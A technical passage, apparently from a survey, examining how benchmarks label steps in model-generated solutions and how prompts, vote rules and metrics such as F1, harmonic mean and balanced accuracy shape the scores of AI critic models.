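For Omni-MATH, the perfect critic would reject 259 solutions that have the right final answer. Under outcome labels, each of these rejections would count as a false alarm, so the critic would score 741 out of 1,000. In general, if half the solutions have the right answer and a share p of those contain a faulty step, the perfect critic scores 1 − p/2.

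Under outcome labels, a critic that ignored the reasoning and checked only the final answer would score 100 percent on all four parts. It would rank above a critic that reads every step, and the gap would grow with the difficulty of the problems. The careful critic would also look too strict, because it would reject more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions labeled correct. On GSM8K the effect is small enough to ignore for most purposes, so outcome labels are less of a worry for Google CriticBench's grade-school problems than they would be for olympiad problems.

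The Omni-MATH figure is harder to interpret because some of the items are open-ended. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) count 10.3 percent of ProcessBench's items as open-ended, all of them from Omni-MATH, or about 350 of its 1,000 items. Some of these may ask for an argument rather than a number, in which case "the right final answer" means little. Some of the faulty steps may also be missing justifications rather than false statements, and the labels don't show how many. But the discarding probably removed more faulty solutions than sound ones, which would make the true rates higher. The rise from 3.5 percent to 32.2 percent across the other three sources doesn't depend on the open-ended items, and Zheng and colleagues found that every generator made more such errors on the harder problems. All the generators were open models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates for current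 models may be quite different.

The same finding casts doubt on an automatic way of labelling steps, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right final answer. A completion can reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by luck or because the model corrects the mistake. The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models label the steps of 1,000 solutions this way. The labels matched on only 79 percent of the steps, and the rate was lower for longer solutions.

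### Other ways to get step labels

A year before ProcessBench, *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had annotators record the first wrong step in solutions to grade-school problems, why it was wrong, and what the right reasoning would have been. The written reason can be used to check a critic's explanation as well as its verdict. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. The team then rechecked half of the labels, and the researchers inspected about a tenth.

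Having a supervisor decide keeps the disputed solutions in the benchmark, whereas Zheng and colleagues would have discarded many of them. But the hardest labels may then rest on one person's judgement. That seems acceptable for grade-school arithmetic but would be harder to defend for Omni-MATH, where even the solutions that were kept often needed a fourth or fifth expert.

#### Letting the annotators argue

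*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended step labels beyond mathematics to scientific and logical questions. The scientific questions cover physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and the logical ones cover five kinds of reasoning, such as deduction and analogy. Annotators recorded the first wrong step, its type and its cause. They had bachelor's degrees, and those who labelled scientific questions had degrees in the relevant subject. They could skip items beyond their knowledge.

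When three annotators disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their minds. Sun and colleagues kept an item if at least two of the three then agreed. They discarded about 15 percent of the solutions, including any whose final answer was marked wrong but in which the annotators found no error. This rule removes sound solutions that the answer key wrongly marks as incorrect, which is useful because the scientific questions come from MMLU-Pro, whose key has many known errors.

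The discard rate is half that of ProcessBench, but errors in science and logic aren't necessarily easier to place, because two votes out of three are easier to get than three out of five, particularly after a discussion. Discussion can correct a careless slip, but it can also lead an annotator to give way to a more confident colleague, and both count as agreement in the statistics. Sun and colleagues also report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4 percent of the items overall, yet their figures for the nine subjects average about 81 percent. The subjects are nearly equal in size, so the overall figure and the subject figures can't both be right.

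#### Five hundred hours for two hundred solutions

Pandit and colleagues spent far more effort on far fewer solutions. In October 2025 they published labels for every step of 200 solutions to olympiad problems, mostly proofs, by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of the time. The 80 problems came from recent competitions, which reduces the risk that critics have seen them in training. The models divided their own solutions into steps.

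Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each solution and others reviewed it in three further rounds. Grading took 90 minutes on average and reviewing 63 minutes, or about 510 hours for the whole set and 16 minutes per step. By comparison, Sun and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per solution and earned 2 dollars for each.

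Marking the first wrong step in a proof takes some rules that calculations don't need. When a solution said that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotators had to check that it does. When a proof left out a case, there was no wrong sentence to mark, so the rule was to mark the step that draws the conclusion. In one solution, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but dealt with only one of them, so the proof would fail even if every sentence about that case were true. The annotators also had the official solutions, with a reminder that other approaches may be just as valid. They could use language models as an aid, which carries a small risk that the labels and the critics share the same mistakes.

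Few solutions are entirely correct under the strict standard. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps. Critics' scores in the paper are multiples of 1/42 for correct solutions and 1/158 for faulty ones, which implies that only 42 of the 200 solutions are entirely correct. Wrongly flagging one of those 42 therefore raises a critic's false-alarm rate by more than two percentage points.

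#### Two models and a human check

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, used models to decide where people should spend their time. The responses answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each labelled every step, and the amount of disagreement between them decided what happened next:

- If the two models agreed on everything, the response passed, and people checked only a sample of 200.
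- If they disagreed a little, two people labelled the response independently and a third settled any differences.
- If they disagreed a lot, people first looked for garbled reasoning or badly divided steps and threw those responses out. The rest went through the same human labelling.

Zhao and colleagues chose models from two companies to make shared mistakes less likely. But most of the shared mistakes still go unreviewed, as they do with Lin and colleagues' pairing of GPT-4 and automatic rules.

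The sample was supposed to test for this. The two people who reviewed it agreed with each other on the positions of errors more than 95 percent of the time, which shows how consistent they were. But the paper's account of the sample doesn't give the figure needed for this test, which is how often they agreed with the two models.

Zhao and colleagues also instructed the models to count a false claim as an error only if a later step or the final answer relies on it. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to record every error, however minor. A critic that pointed out a false but harmless remark would therefore be correct under Pandit and colleagues' rules but raise a false alarm under Zhao and colleagues'. The instructions refer to this rule as the ProcessBench convention, although Zheng and colleagues' definition of an error contains no such condition.

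| Benchmark | Responses | Generators | What the labels record | What happens to a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K, by Zeng and colleagues | 2,999 | 1 | First wrong step and the reason | A supervisor reviews it |
| ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues | 3,400 | 12 | First wrong step | Up to two more annotators, then discarded |
| Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues | 200 | 3 | Every step | Three rounds of review |
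| LSR-Ben, by Sun and colleagues | 3,595 | 15 | First wrong step, its type and its cause | Two rounds of discussion, then discarded if all three differ |
| AudioProcessBench, by Zhao and colleagues | 3,872 | 6 | Every step and the type of error | A third person decides, or discarded if all three differ |

### Errors after the first

Stopping at the first error makes sense if the solution never recovers from it. That is usually true of short solutions, but models that reason at length often correct their mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues argue that steps after the first error should then be labelled too, and propose two rules for labelling training data for process reward models. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new and error-free approach, is correct.

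Suppose the generator in the razors example had caught its mistake halfway through:

| Step | What it says | First-error label | Propagation and cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two packs hold 8 razors | Correct | Correct |
| 1 | The bill is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 dollars | First error | Wrong |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 dollars each | None | Wrong |
| 3 | But the second pack is free, so the bill is 4 − 2 = 2 dollars | None | Correct |
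| 4 | 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 dollars, or 25 cents | None | Correct |

ProcessBench would mark step 1 as the first error in this response, even though a reader would find no fault with the final reasoning or the answer.

Yang, He and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions that all had the right final answer. In the first set every step was correct, and in the second the solutions contained a mistake and then corrected it. The best model accepted 98 percent of the first set and 88 percent of the second. Another accepted 79 percent of the first and 27 percent of the second. They present the drop as a weakness of the models, but by ProcessBench's standard a model is right to reject a solution from the second set, because it contains a wrong step. The two standards can therefore disagree on a large share of items, and a critic trained under one will lose points under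 the other.

Builders who label every step still have to decide how to label a step that follows validly from a mistake. Pandit and colleagues mark it wrong, as the graders of a mathematics competition would. In their example, a solution begins with 1 + 1 = 3, so a next step that adds 5 and gets 8 is also wrong. Zhao and colleagues are more lenient. They mark a step correct if it only restates the situation, but if it uses the mistake to move towards an answer, they mark it wrong and give it the same error type as the original mistake. If an early step reports a dog's bark that isn't in the recording, and a later step uses the bark to choose an option, both count as errors about what can be heard.

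Labels for every step carry more information than a first-error label, since they identify the first error and also show which later parts of a proof remain valid after it, such as a second case that doesn't depend on the first. But they take more work, and most of the extra labels are for steps on which Zheng and colleagues expected people to disagree. Marking the first error is probably enough for a benchmark of finished solutions, but it is misleading for reasoning that corrects its own mistakes. A benchmark can avoid this problem by collecting only finished write-ups, as Pandit and colleagues did by asking for proofs in the style of an exam answer.

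### Steps in code and in factual answers

The simplest choice for code is to treat each line as a step. MR-GSM8K does this for 222 responses in which the model solved a grade-school problem by writing a short program. The programs average between six and seven lines, and the first error comes around the fourth. Treating lines as steps works here because such a program is close to a written calculation, where each line uses the results of the lines above it.

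Marking the first wrong step works less well for programs like those in HumanEval. For example, one faulty program looks for two close numbers in a list but compares only neighbours. Sorting the list first would fix it, which puts the error where a line is missing. Comparing every pair would also fix it, which puts the error in the loop. Two experts who understand the bug could therefore name different lines. A program with loops and functions also doesn't run in the order it is written, so "earliest" could mean first on the page or first to run.

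One solution, based on Pandit and colleagues' rule for missing cases, is to mark the line that returns the result whenever something is missing. That would make the labels consistent but would give little indication of where the program needs repair. An input on which the program fails may be a better label than a line number, because it proves the program wrong whichever line one blames. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that their rules for propagation and cessation could also apply to coding. These rules would fit the reasoning a model writes before its program more easily than the program itself, since a finished program rarely contains a mistake followed by its correction.

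In a factual answer, the natural step is a single claim. AudioProcessBench, by Zhao and colleagues, comes close to this with its instructions to divide a response after each observation, inference, recalled fact or conclusion. A typical step might be the claim that a recording contains a particular sound.

Some factual answers are chains of reasoning, and their first error matters in the same way as in mathematics. In the argument that Venus is the closest planet to Earth, for example, the first error is the false premise about average distance. Other answers are closer to lists. If a short biography gives the wrong year of birth and then the wrong university, neither mistake depends on the other, and the year comes first only because the model happened to write it first. Labelling only the first error would miss the wrong university, which a critic should also find, so each claim needs its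 own label.

Checking claims also requires different work from checking deductions. Sun and colleagues separate *factual errors*, which contradict something stated in the question, from *knowledge-based errors*, which bring in false information from outside. An annotator can find the first kind by rereading the question, but must know or look up the facts to find the second. Knowledge-based errors made up 43.5 percent of the errors in biology and 13.0 percent in chemistry, where almost half of the errors were calculation errors. They did not occur in four of the five kinds of logical reasoning, at least partly because some of those datasets leave out questions that need outside knowledge.

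Some responses don't divide into steps. Zeng and colleagues concede that their method may not suit work such as humanities essays, which must be understood as a whole before they can be judged or improved. An essay can be unbalanced or fail to answer the question even if every sentence in it is true, and labeling individual sentences would not reveal those faults.

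## Prompting critics and scoring their verdicts

The prompt, the method of extracting the verdict and the choice of metric can each change the same critic's score on the same items by ten points or more.

### The test run

For the mathematics part of Google CriticBench, Luo and colleagues wrote a prompt that puts the critic in the role of a grade-school teacher. It lists a few grading principles, then gives five completed examples, each with a question, a student's answer, an analysis and a judgment. The item to judge comes last. They used this *few-shot* format because most of their critics were pretrained models without instruction training. A *zero-shot* prompt, which has instructions but no examples, could have made these models' ability look lower than it was.

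Every example ends with the word "Judgment" followed by "correct" or "incorrect". A program searches the critic's output for this pattern and takes "correct" or "incorrect" as the verdict. Luo and colleagues ran each critic eight times at a temperature of 0.6 and reported the average accuracy.

For the Tsinghua CriticBench, Lin and colleagues compared three prompts, all with greedy decoding. With the first, which is zero-shot, the model gives a verdict without an analysis. With the second, also zero-shot, it writes an analysis and then a verdict, both in JSON. The third is few-shot, and its examples show reasoning before the verdict.

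For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues sampled eight outputs per item from each open model and took the most common answer.

### How much the format matters

Some outputs contain no readable verdict, because the critic runs on too long or ignores the format. Luo and colleagues treat these as verdicts of "correct" and say they are rare. The rule matters more for a critic that often breaks the format. Suppose a critic gives no readable verdict on 10 percent of a balanced benchmark and is right on 80 percent of the rest. Its accuracy is 77 percent if missing verdicts are treated as "correct", 72 percent if they count as mistakes, and 80 percent if the builder leaves them out. Treating them as "correct" also makes the critic look more lenient than it is, since every unreadable output on a wrong response becomes a missed error. It is better to count missing verdicts as mistakes and publish how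 many there were.

The prompt can change how often a critic finds fault. In the Tsinghua CriticBench, where 51.63 percent of the responses are wrong, Vicuna-13b called 22.04 percent of the responses incorrect when it gave only a verdict, but 4.8 percent when it had to write an analysis first. Lin and colleagues attribute this to too little training on critique. Trouble with the JSON format could also have contributed, since an output without a readable verdict can't count as calling a response incorrect.

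The second prompt made Vicuna-13b flag far fewer responses, and its F1 score (explained below) fell from 41.0 to 11.8. If both scores come from all the items pooled together, about 69 percent of the flagged responses were actually wrong under each prompt, so the flags were about as reliable as before.

The wording of the prompt may also affect scores. Both zero-shot prompts instruct the critic to review "your previous answer" and find problems with it, although another model usually wrote the answer. A model trained to be obliging may well report problems when told to find them. Four of the five chat models trained on human feedback scored higher with the verdict-only prompt than with the few-shot one, contrary to Lin and colleagues' conclusion that few-shot prompts are always the better choice. LLaMA-2-7b chat, for example, scored 60.5 with the verdict-only prompt and 42.3 with the few-shot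 one.

Stronger models still judge less accurately under some prompts. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had graded. Of the three prompts they took from earlier studies, the one that demands a strict check of every step caused the largest drop in accuracy for every model. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort lost 27.3 percent. The strict prompt made critics reject many correct proofs, perhaps because a step that looks unjustified on its own can make sense in the proof as a whole.

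#### One verdict or a vote

A critic that samples its words at random can give different verdicts on the same item. Naik and colleagues asked each model for three verdicts per proof and measured *self-consistency*, the share of proofs on which all three agreed. The smaller open models were at most about 10 percent behind the frontier models in accuracy but up to 25 percent behind in self-consistency. High self-consistency doesn't show that a critic judges well, because a critic that rejects every proof is also perfectly consistent.

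Averaging a critic's accuracy over several runs measures how often a single verdict is correct, while taking a majority vote exaggerates the critic's tendency on each item. If a critic has a 60 percent chance of judging each item correctly, its average accuracy over many runs is 60 percent, but a majority of nine independent verdicts is right 73 percent of the time. On items where its chance is 40 percent, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time.

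Both effects appear in the 2024 ProcessBench results. The table gives scores averaged over the benchmark's four parts. For single outputs, which come from greedy decoding, the averages are calculated from Zheng and colleagues' separate figures for each part.

| Critic | Single output | Vote of eight |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.1 | 5.1 |
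| GPT-4o | 61.9 | not reported |

Zheng and colleagues describe QwQ-32B-Preview as competitive with GPT-4o, but they compare a vote over eight QwQ outputs with a single GPT-4o output. On single outputs, QwQ was well behind. Greedy decoding may work badly for a model that reasons at length, so QwQ's single-output score of 49.1 could underestimate what one sampled output would achieve. Voting hurt Llama-3.1-8B because the model already rejected most correct solutions, and voting made it reject even more.

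A vote can use a threshold other than a simple majority. Naik and colleagues built a system that judges each proof twelve times, five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised prompts. It accepts the proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are "correct". Raising this threshold would catch more errors but cause more false alarms. On one of their three sets of proofs, the system raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. Because the system makes twelve calls per proof, a fair comparison would allow another critic twelve calls too.

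Some process reward models return a number rather than a verdict for each step, so the tester has to choose a cutoff. For two such models, Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that scored best on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and used it on all four parts. That gave the models a small advantage on GSM8K. When they chose a separate cutoff for each part, the larger model's score on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1. They present these results as an upper bound, because in practice nobody could tune the cutoff on the test items.

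### Four ways to score the same verdicts

Two rates describe a critic's verdicts. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong responses that it flags, and the *pass rate* is the share of correct responses that it accepts. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the pass rate. Four common scores combine these rates in different ways:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. It is an average of the two rates in which each rate counts in proportion to the number of items behind it.
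- *Balanced accuracy* is the plain average of the two rates, (catch rate + pass rate) ÷ 2. Naik and colleagues use it.
- *F1 on the "incorrect" class* combines the catch rate with *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are really wrong. It equals 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate). Lin and colleagues use it.
- The *harmonic mean of the two rates* is 2 × catch rate × pass rate ÷ (catch rate + pass rate). Zheng and colleagues use it for ProcessBench and also call it F1.

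Google CriticBench has equal numbers of answers labeled correct and incorrect, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. On ProcessBench, the catch rate is lower than it would be if only the verdict counted, because the critic must also identify the first wrong step.

Suppose two critics judge a benchmark where 51.63 percent of the responses are wrong, as in the Tsinghua CriticBench. The first flags every response as wrong. The second is cautious, catching 20 percent of the wrong responses and passing 95 percent of the correct ones.

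| Score | Flags everything | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| F1 on the "incorrect" class | 68.1 | 32.1 |
| Harmonic mean of the two rates | 0 | 33.0 |

The first critic flags every response as wrong without reading any of them, yet its F1 is more than twice that of the cautious critic. Its catch rate is 100 percent, and its precision is 51.63 percent, the share of responses that are wrong. The cautious critic's flags are right 81 percent of the time, but it misses most errors, and F1 gives no direct credit for the correct responses it accepts.

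The harmonic mean gives the two critics very different scores because it is low whenever either rate is low. Zheng and colleagues chose it so that critics wouldn't score well if they were too harsh or too lenient. Some real critics in their study were almost as one-sided as the invented one. On the GSM8K part, Llama-3.1-8B passed only 6.2 percent of the correct solutions and located 44.4 percent of the errors, for a score of 10.9. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed every correct solution but located only 7.7 percent of the errors, for a score of 14.3. The scores are similar, although the first critic would be of little use for approving solutions and the second for finding mistakes.

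The harmonic mean can also give a critic that guesses the same score as one with some skill. A critic that flags 21 percent of responses at random has a catch rate of 21 percent and a pass rate of 79 percent, so its harmonic mean is about 33 percent, the same as the cautious critic's. Balanced accuracy separates them, because random flagging scores 50 percent whatever share the critic flags, and the cautious critic scores 57.5 percent.

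Balanced accuracy is therefore the best single number for comparing how well critics tell right from wrong, but it doesn't show whether a critic tends to accept or reject responses. A critic that judges 95 percent of correct responses and 55 percent of wrong ones accurately scores 75 percent, and so does a critic with those rates reversed. Publishing both rates shows the difference, and readers who know the share of wrong responses can use them to calculate any of the four scores.

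### F1 scores below the flag-everything line

Lin and colleagues compare their critics with a coin-flip baseline, which has an F1 of 50.80. AZero-skill critic that flagged every answer would score 68.1. In early 2024, eight of their fifteen general models beat the coin-flip baseline with the few-shot prompt, but only GPT-4, at 86.0, also beat 68.1. GPT-3.5 scored 59.9 and Mixtral-8×7b 64.0. Auto-J and UltraCM, which were trained specifically to critique, also scored between the two baselines with the prompt used for them, at 65.3 and 61.1.

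The comparison is approximate because Lin and colleagues report their scores as averages, whereas 68.1 is the F1 of all the items pooled. An average of F1 scores over separate datasets usually differs from the pooled F1.

A critic with some skill can still score below 68.1, as the cautious critic above would with 32.1. Random flagging can also beat 50.8 if it flags more than half of the responses. Flagging about 71 percent at random would match GPT-3.5's 59.9, and flagging about 73 percent would match LLaMA-2-7b chat's 60.5 with the verdict-only prompt. So the scores alone don't support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that models above 13 billion parameters have some critique ability, although it may be true. The number of responses that each model flagged would help settle the question.

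The share of wrong responses also differs between subjects, so the same F1 score can mean different things. The table shows few-shot scores beside the two simple baselines. The flag-everything scores are determined by the share of wrong responses.

| Kind of reasoning | Wrong responses | Coin flip | Flag everything | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 66% | 57.1 | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 |
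| Commonsense | 44% | 46.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 |
| Symbolic | 35% | 40.8 | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 |
| Coding | 63% | 55.7 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 |
| Algorithmic | 34% | 40.5 | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

GPT-3.5 scores about the same on mathematical and symbolic reasoning, but its mathematical score is 18 points below what a critic would get by flagging every response, while its symbolic score is 13 points above. Its best score, on coding, is also below that baseline. By contrast, the share of wrong responses doesn't explain the critics' poor results on algorithmic tasks. Algorithmic and symbolic tasks have nearly the same share, yet the fifteen models averaged 26.8 on algorithmic tasks and 49.7 on symbolic ones.

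### When errors are rare

Benchmarks usually contain many wrong responses, often about half, because builders need enough errors to measure. A good generator on ordinary tasks may be wrong far less often, so a critic with the same error rates would raise a larger share of false alarms among the responses it flags.

Suppose a critic catches 80 percent of errors and raises false alarms on 20 percent of correct responses. If 50 of 1,000 responses are wrong, the critic catches 40 of them but also flags 190 of the 950 correct ones, so only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17 percent, are right. If half the responses were wrong, 80 percent of its alarms would be right.

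In general, if π is the share of wrong responses, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the precision is

πc ÷ (πc + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, the false-alarm rate matters most. At π = 0.05, this critic would have to cut its false alarms from 20 percent of correct responses to about 4 percent for half of its alarms to be right. Raising the catch rate to 100 percent without reducing false alarms would lift precision to only 21 percent.

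The critic's balanced accuracy and harmonic mean are 80 percent at either error rate, but its F1 falls from 80 to 29 percent when errors become rare. Its accuracy also stays at 80 percent, but at the lower error rate a critic that accepted every answer would reach 95 percent.

Such a critic can still be useful. Of the 770 responses it accepts, only 10 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted responses is 1.3 percent instead of 5 percent. This may be worthwhile if a person can check the 230 alarms with little effort. If flagged answers are automatically revised, most of them will already have been correct.

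A developer can predict how a critic will do in practice by putting the expected error rate into the formula along with the two rates from a benchmark. This assumes the errors are about equally hard to detect in both settings. The convincing wrong answers in Google CriticBench would probably make the catch rate lower than it would be in ordinary use.

### Many items from few problems

In 2023, PaLM-2-L correctly judged 54.14 percent of the 1,082 programs in Google CriticBench. If each program were an independent test, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3 points either way, and the whole range, from 51.2 to 57.1, would be above chance.

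But the programs come from at most 164 HumanEval problems, so they aren't independent tests. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per problem, about 6.6, and ρ is how strongly results on the same problem are correlated, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones.

| ρ | Margin of error | Range for a score of 54.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 points | 51.2 to 57.1 |
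| 0.3 | 4.9 points | 49.3 to 59.0 |
| 1 | 7.6 points | 46.5 to 61.8 |

With a moderate ρ of 0.3, the range includes 50 percent, so the score no longer shows that PaLM-2-L did better than guessing. Averaging eight runs reduces the noise from random sampling, but it doesn't fix this because the critic still judges the same 164 problems.

The true ρ isn't known, and the pairing of correct and incorrect programs could make it negative. If a critic accepts every program for a problem, it gets exactly half of that problem's items right, so overall accuracy varies less than it would if the items were unrelated. This cancellation doesn't occur in the catch rate or the pass rate. For example, the same critic misses every incorrect program for that problem, which lowers the catch rate with nothing to offset it.

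The simplest way to allow for this is to resample problems rather than items when estimating the uncertainty. A program picks 164 problems at random, with repeats allowed, takes all their items and recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the scores gives a range that accounts for any relationships among the results. To compare two critics, the program calculates the difference between their scores in each round. Both critics face the same problems, so the difference is often more certain than either score.

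### Baselines that don't read the response

A few trivial critics would make published scores much easier to interpret. They cost almost nothing to run:

- **Two constant critics.** One flags everything and the other flags nothing. They show what a metric gives to a critic with no skill.
- **A random critic that flags as often as the critic under test.** This separates skill from a tendency to flag. With the verdict-only prompt, Vicuna-13b scored 41.0, which is below the coin-flip baseline. But a random critic that flagged 22.04 percent of the responses would have scored only 30.9. Vicuna-13b therefore seems to have had some skill, hidden by its reluctance to flag.
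- **A critic that looks only at length.** It flags responses above or below a length chosen on separate data. This reveals whether length gives away the label.

The published figures for ProcessBench are enough to estimate a length baseline. In the Omni-MATH subset, 92.5 percent of the faulty solutions have at least five steps, compared with 81.7 percent of the correct ones. If a critic only had to give verdicts, flagging every solution with five or more steps would give it a catch rate of 92.5 percent, a pass rate of 18.3 percent and a balanced accuracy of 55.4 percent. Length is a weak clue, but a balanced accuracy of 56 percent would still not show that a critic had followed the mathematics.

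Google CriticBench favours longer responses under both labels to keep length from revealing the label, and a baseline that judges by length alone would test whether this worked. A critic that always names the same early step when it flags a solution is also a sensible baseline for benchmarks with step labels, because many first errors in ProcessBench occur near the beginning of the solution.

### Choosing between two responses

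In another common test, the critic sees two responses to the same query, one correct and one incorrect, and must choose the better one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such pairs for code. Each pair consists of two programs for the same problem, two repairs of a faulty program, or two test cases, only one of which has the right expected output. The problems come from programming contests held between May 2023 and April 2025.

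Guessing would score 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 26 models, averaging 82.1 percent over the three tasks. Models that don't reason at length before answering mostly scored below 60 percent.

When Jiang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, accuracy changed by as much as 14 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tended to prefer the second response. Jiang's team therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a critic that always picked the first response would score exactly 50 percent.

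When a critic chooses between two responses, it doesn't need a threshold for accepting either one. A harsh critic may reject both responses when it sees them separately but still recognise the better one when it sees them together. Suppose a critic judges both responses separately, picks the one it accepts, and flips a coin if it accepts both or neither. Its expected accuracy on pairs then equals its balanced accuracy on single responses. Any accuracy above that comes from comparing the responses directly.

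Jiang and colleagues tested how much comparison helps models judge code. They had ten models score programs individually from 1 to 5, then counted the higher-scoring program in each pair as the model's choice. About half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B picked the correct program in 46.1 percent of pairs and the wrong one in 7.3 percent, and tied on 46.6 percent. When it compared the two programs directly, it chose correctly 76.9 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs works better for judging code than scoring programs separately.

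Much of this gap comes from how ties are counted. If a coin flip settled each tie, QwQ would reach about 69 percent with separate scores, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to about 8. For the other nine models, it would be between about 3 and 22 points. Direct comparison would still do better for all ten models, but the test used a five-point scale, so it doesn't show how single verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" would have done.

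Jiang and colleagues sorted pairs by how many strong models judged them correctly, so their "hard" group consists of pairs on which those models failed. This selection lowered the models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the correct program in only 43 percent of the hard pairs for code generation, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that it judges difficult code worse than chance in general.

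A critic comparing a pair can rely on one response being correct. A developer who wants the best of several answers has no such guarantee and needs the critic to choose correctly several times in a row. To imitate this, Jiang and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem and gave credit only if the critic preferred a correct program to every incorrect one. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, earning credit on 44.3 percent of problems, although it chose correctly in about 72 percent of single pairs from the same generator. If all five programs are wrong, a critic that only makes comparisons will still select one of them. To detect the problem, it must be able to judge and reject each program individually.

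## Grading the written critique

Google CriticBench scores only the verdict, which Luo and colleagues describe as assessing the analysis "implicitly". But with only two possible verdicts, a critic can easily reach the right one through a faulty analysis and get full credit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *EnGRICH* about models that choose the better of two responses.

### A false complaint about a wrong answer

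Suppose a critic of the razors response accepts the bill of 6 dollars, which wrongly includes the free pack, but writes that 6 ÷ 8 is 0.65 and so calls the answer incorrect. Its verdict is right, but it has missed the error and rejected a correct division, so anyone who followed its advice would replace one wrong price with another. Checking the critique against a step label would reveal this mistake, because the critic blames the division instead of the bill. This check would not catch a critic that blamed the bill but gave a false reason.

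How often this happens depends on how readily a critic invents errors. Let *c* be its catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, and suppose it finds the real error in a share *r* of the wrong responses. Suppose also that when it overlooks the real error, it invents another as often as it does on correct responses. Then

c = r + (1 − r)f, so r = (c − f) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose that a critic that misses the real error in a wrong response invents one as often as it does in a correct response. A critic with a catch rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent would then find the real error in 75 percent of wrong responses, and only 5 of every 80 catches would rest on an invented error. With rates of 60 and 40 percent, it would find the real error in 33 percent of wrong responses, and 27 of every 60 catches would rest on an invented one. The verdict is therefore a fair proxy for the analysis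 when the critic is strong, but a poor one when the critic is near chance, as most were in 2023. These estimates may be optimistic, because an error the critic misses leaves odd-looking numbers later in the response that it may object to instead.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduate students check critiques that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote for MATH problems with the prompt from the Tsinghua CriticBench. The verdict was right in 81.3 percent of cases, but that includes 26.0 percent in which the critique was poor because it missed the true error in a wrong response or objected to a step in a correct one. The percentages fit a sample of 123 critiques, 100 with the right verdict, of which 32 were poor. So about a third of the right verdicts came with poor critiques, give or take nine percentage points.

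The same check reveals little about critiques with wrong verdicts. The students called those poor only if the analysis contradicted the verdict, so a critique that consistently defended a wrong answer counted as good. The students rated 78 percent of the critiques with wrong verdicts as good, compared with 68 percent of those with right verdicts.

### Comparing with a reference critique

CriticEval grades the text of a critique directly. For each response, Lan and colleagues prepared a reference critique that GPT-4-turbo drafted and people revised. A GPT-4 grader reads the critic's text alongside the reference, writes out its reasoning and gives a score from 1 to 10. The reference counts as an 8, which gives the grader a fixed point of comparison and lets a better critique score higher.

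To test GPT-4-turbo as a grader, Lan and colleagues had three experts score critiques by four models and measured how well its scores matched the experts'. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, and reported it on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Grader | With the reference critique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 36.9 | 19.9 |
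| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

The average for human experts was 79.0. References clearly help, but they do little for a weak grader. GPT-3.5-turbo hardly benefited from the same reference critiques that GPT-4-turbo was given. These figures come from the development set. On the test set, GPT-4-turbo reached 62.9.

In this design, GPT-4 drafts the references, grades the critiques and is also tested as a critic. GPT-4-turbo's critiques scored 7.84 on average, just below the reference, while the next best of the main models, InternLM2-20B, scored 6.03. Because the grader compares each critique with a text based on GPT-4's draft, it could easily favor GPT-4's choice of points, and human revision would remove only part of that advantage. GPT-4-turbo may well have been the best critic of its time even so. Lan and colleagues also checked whether the grader favored long critiques, a familiar bias,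 and found no sign of it.

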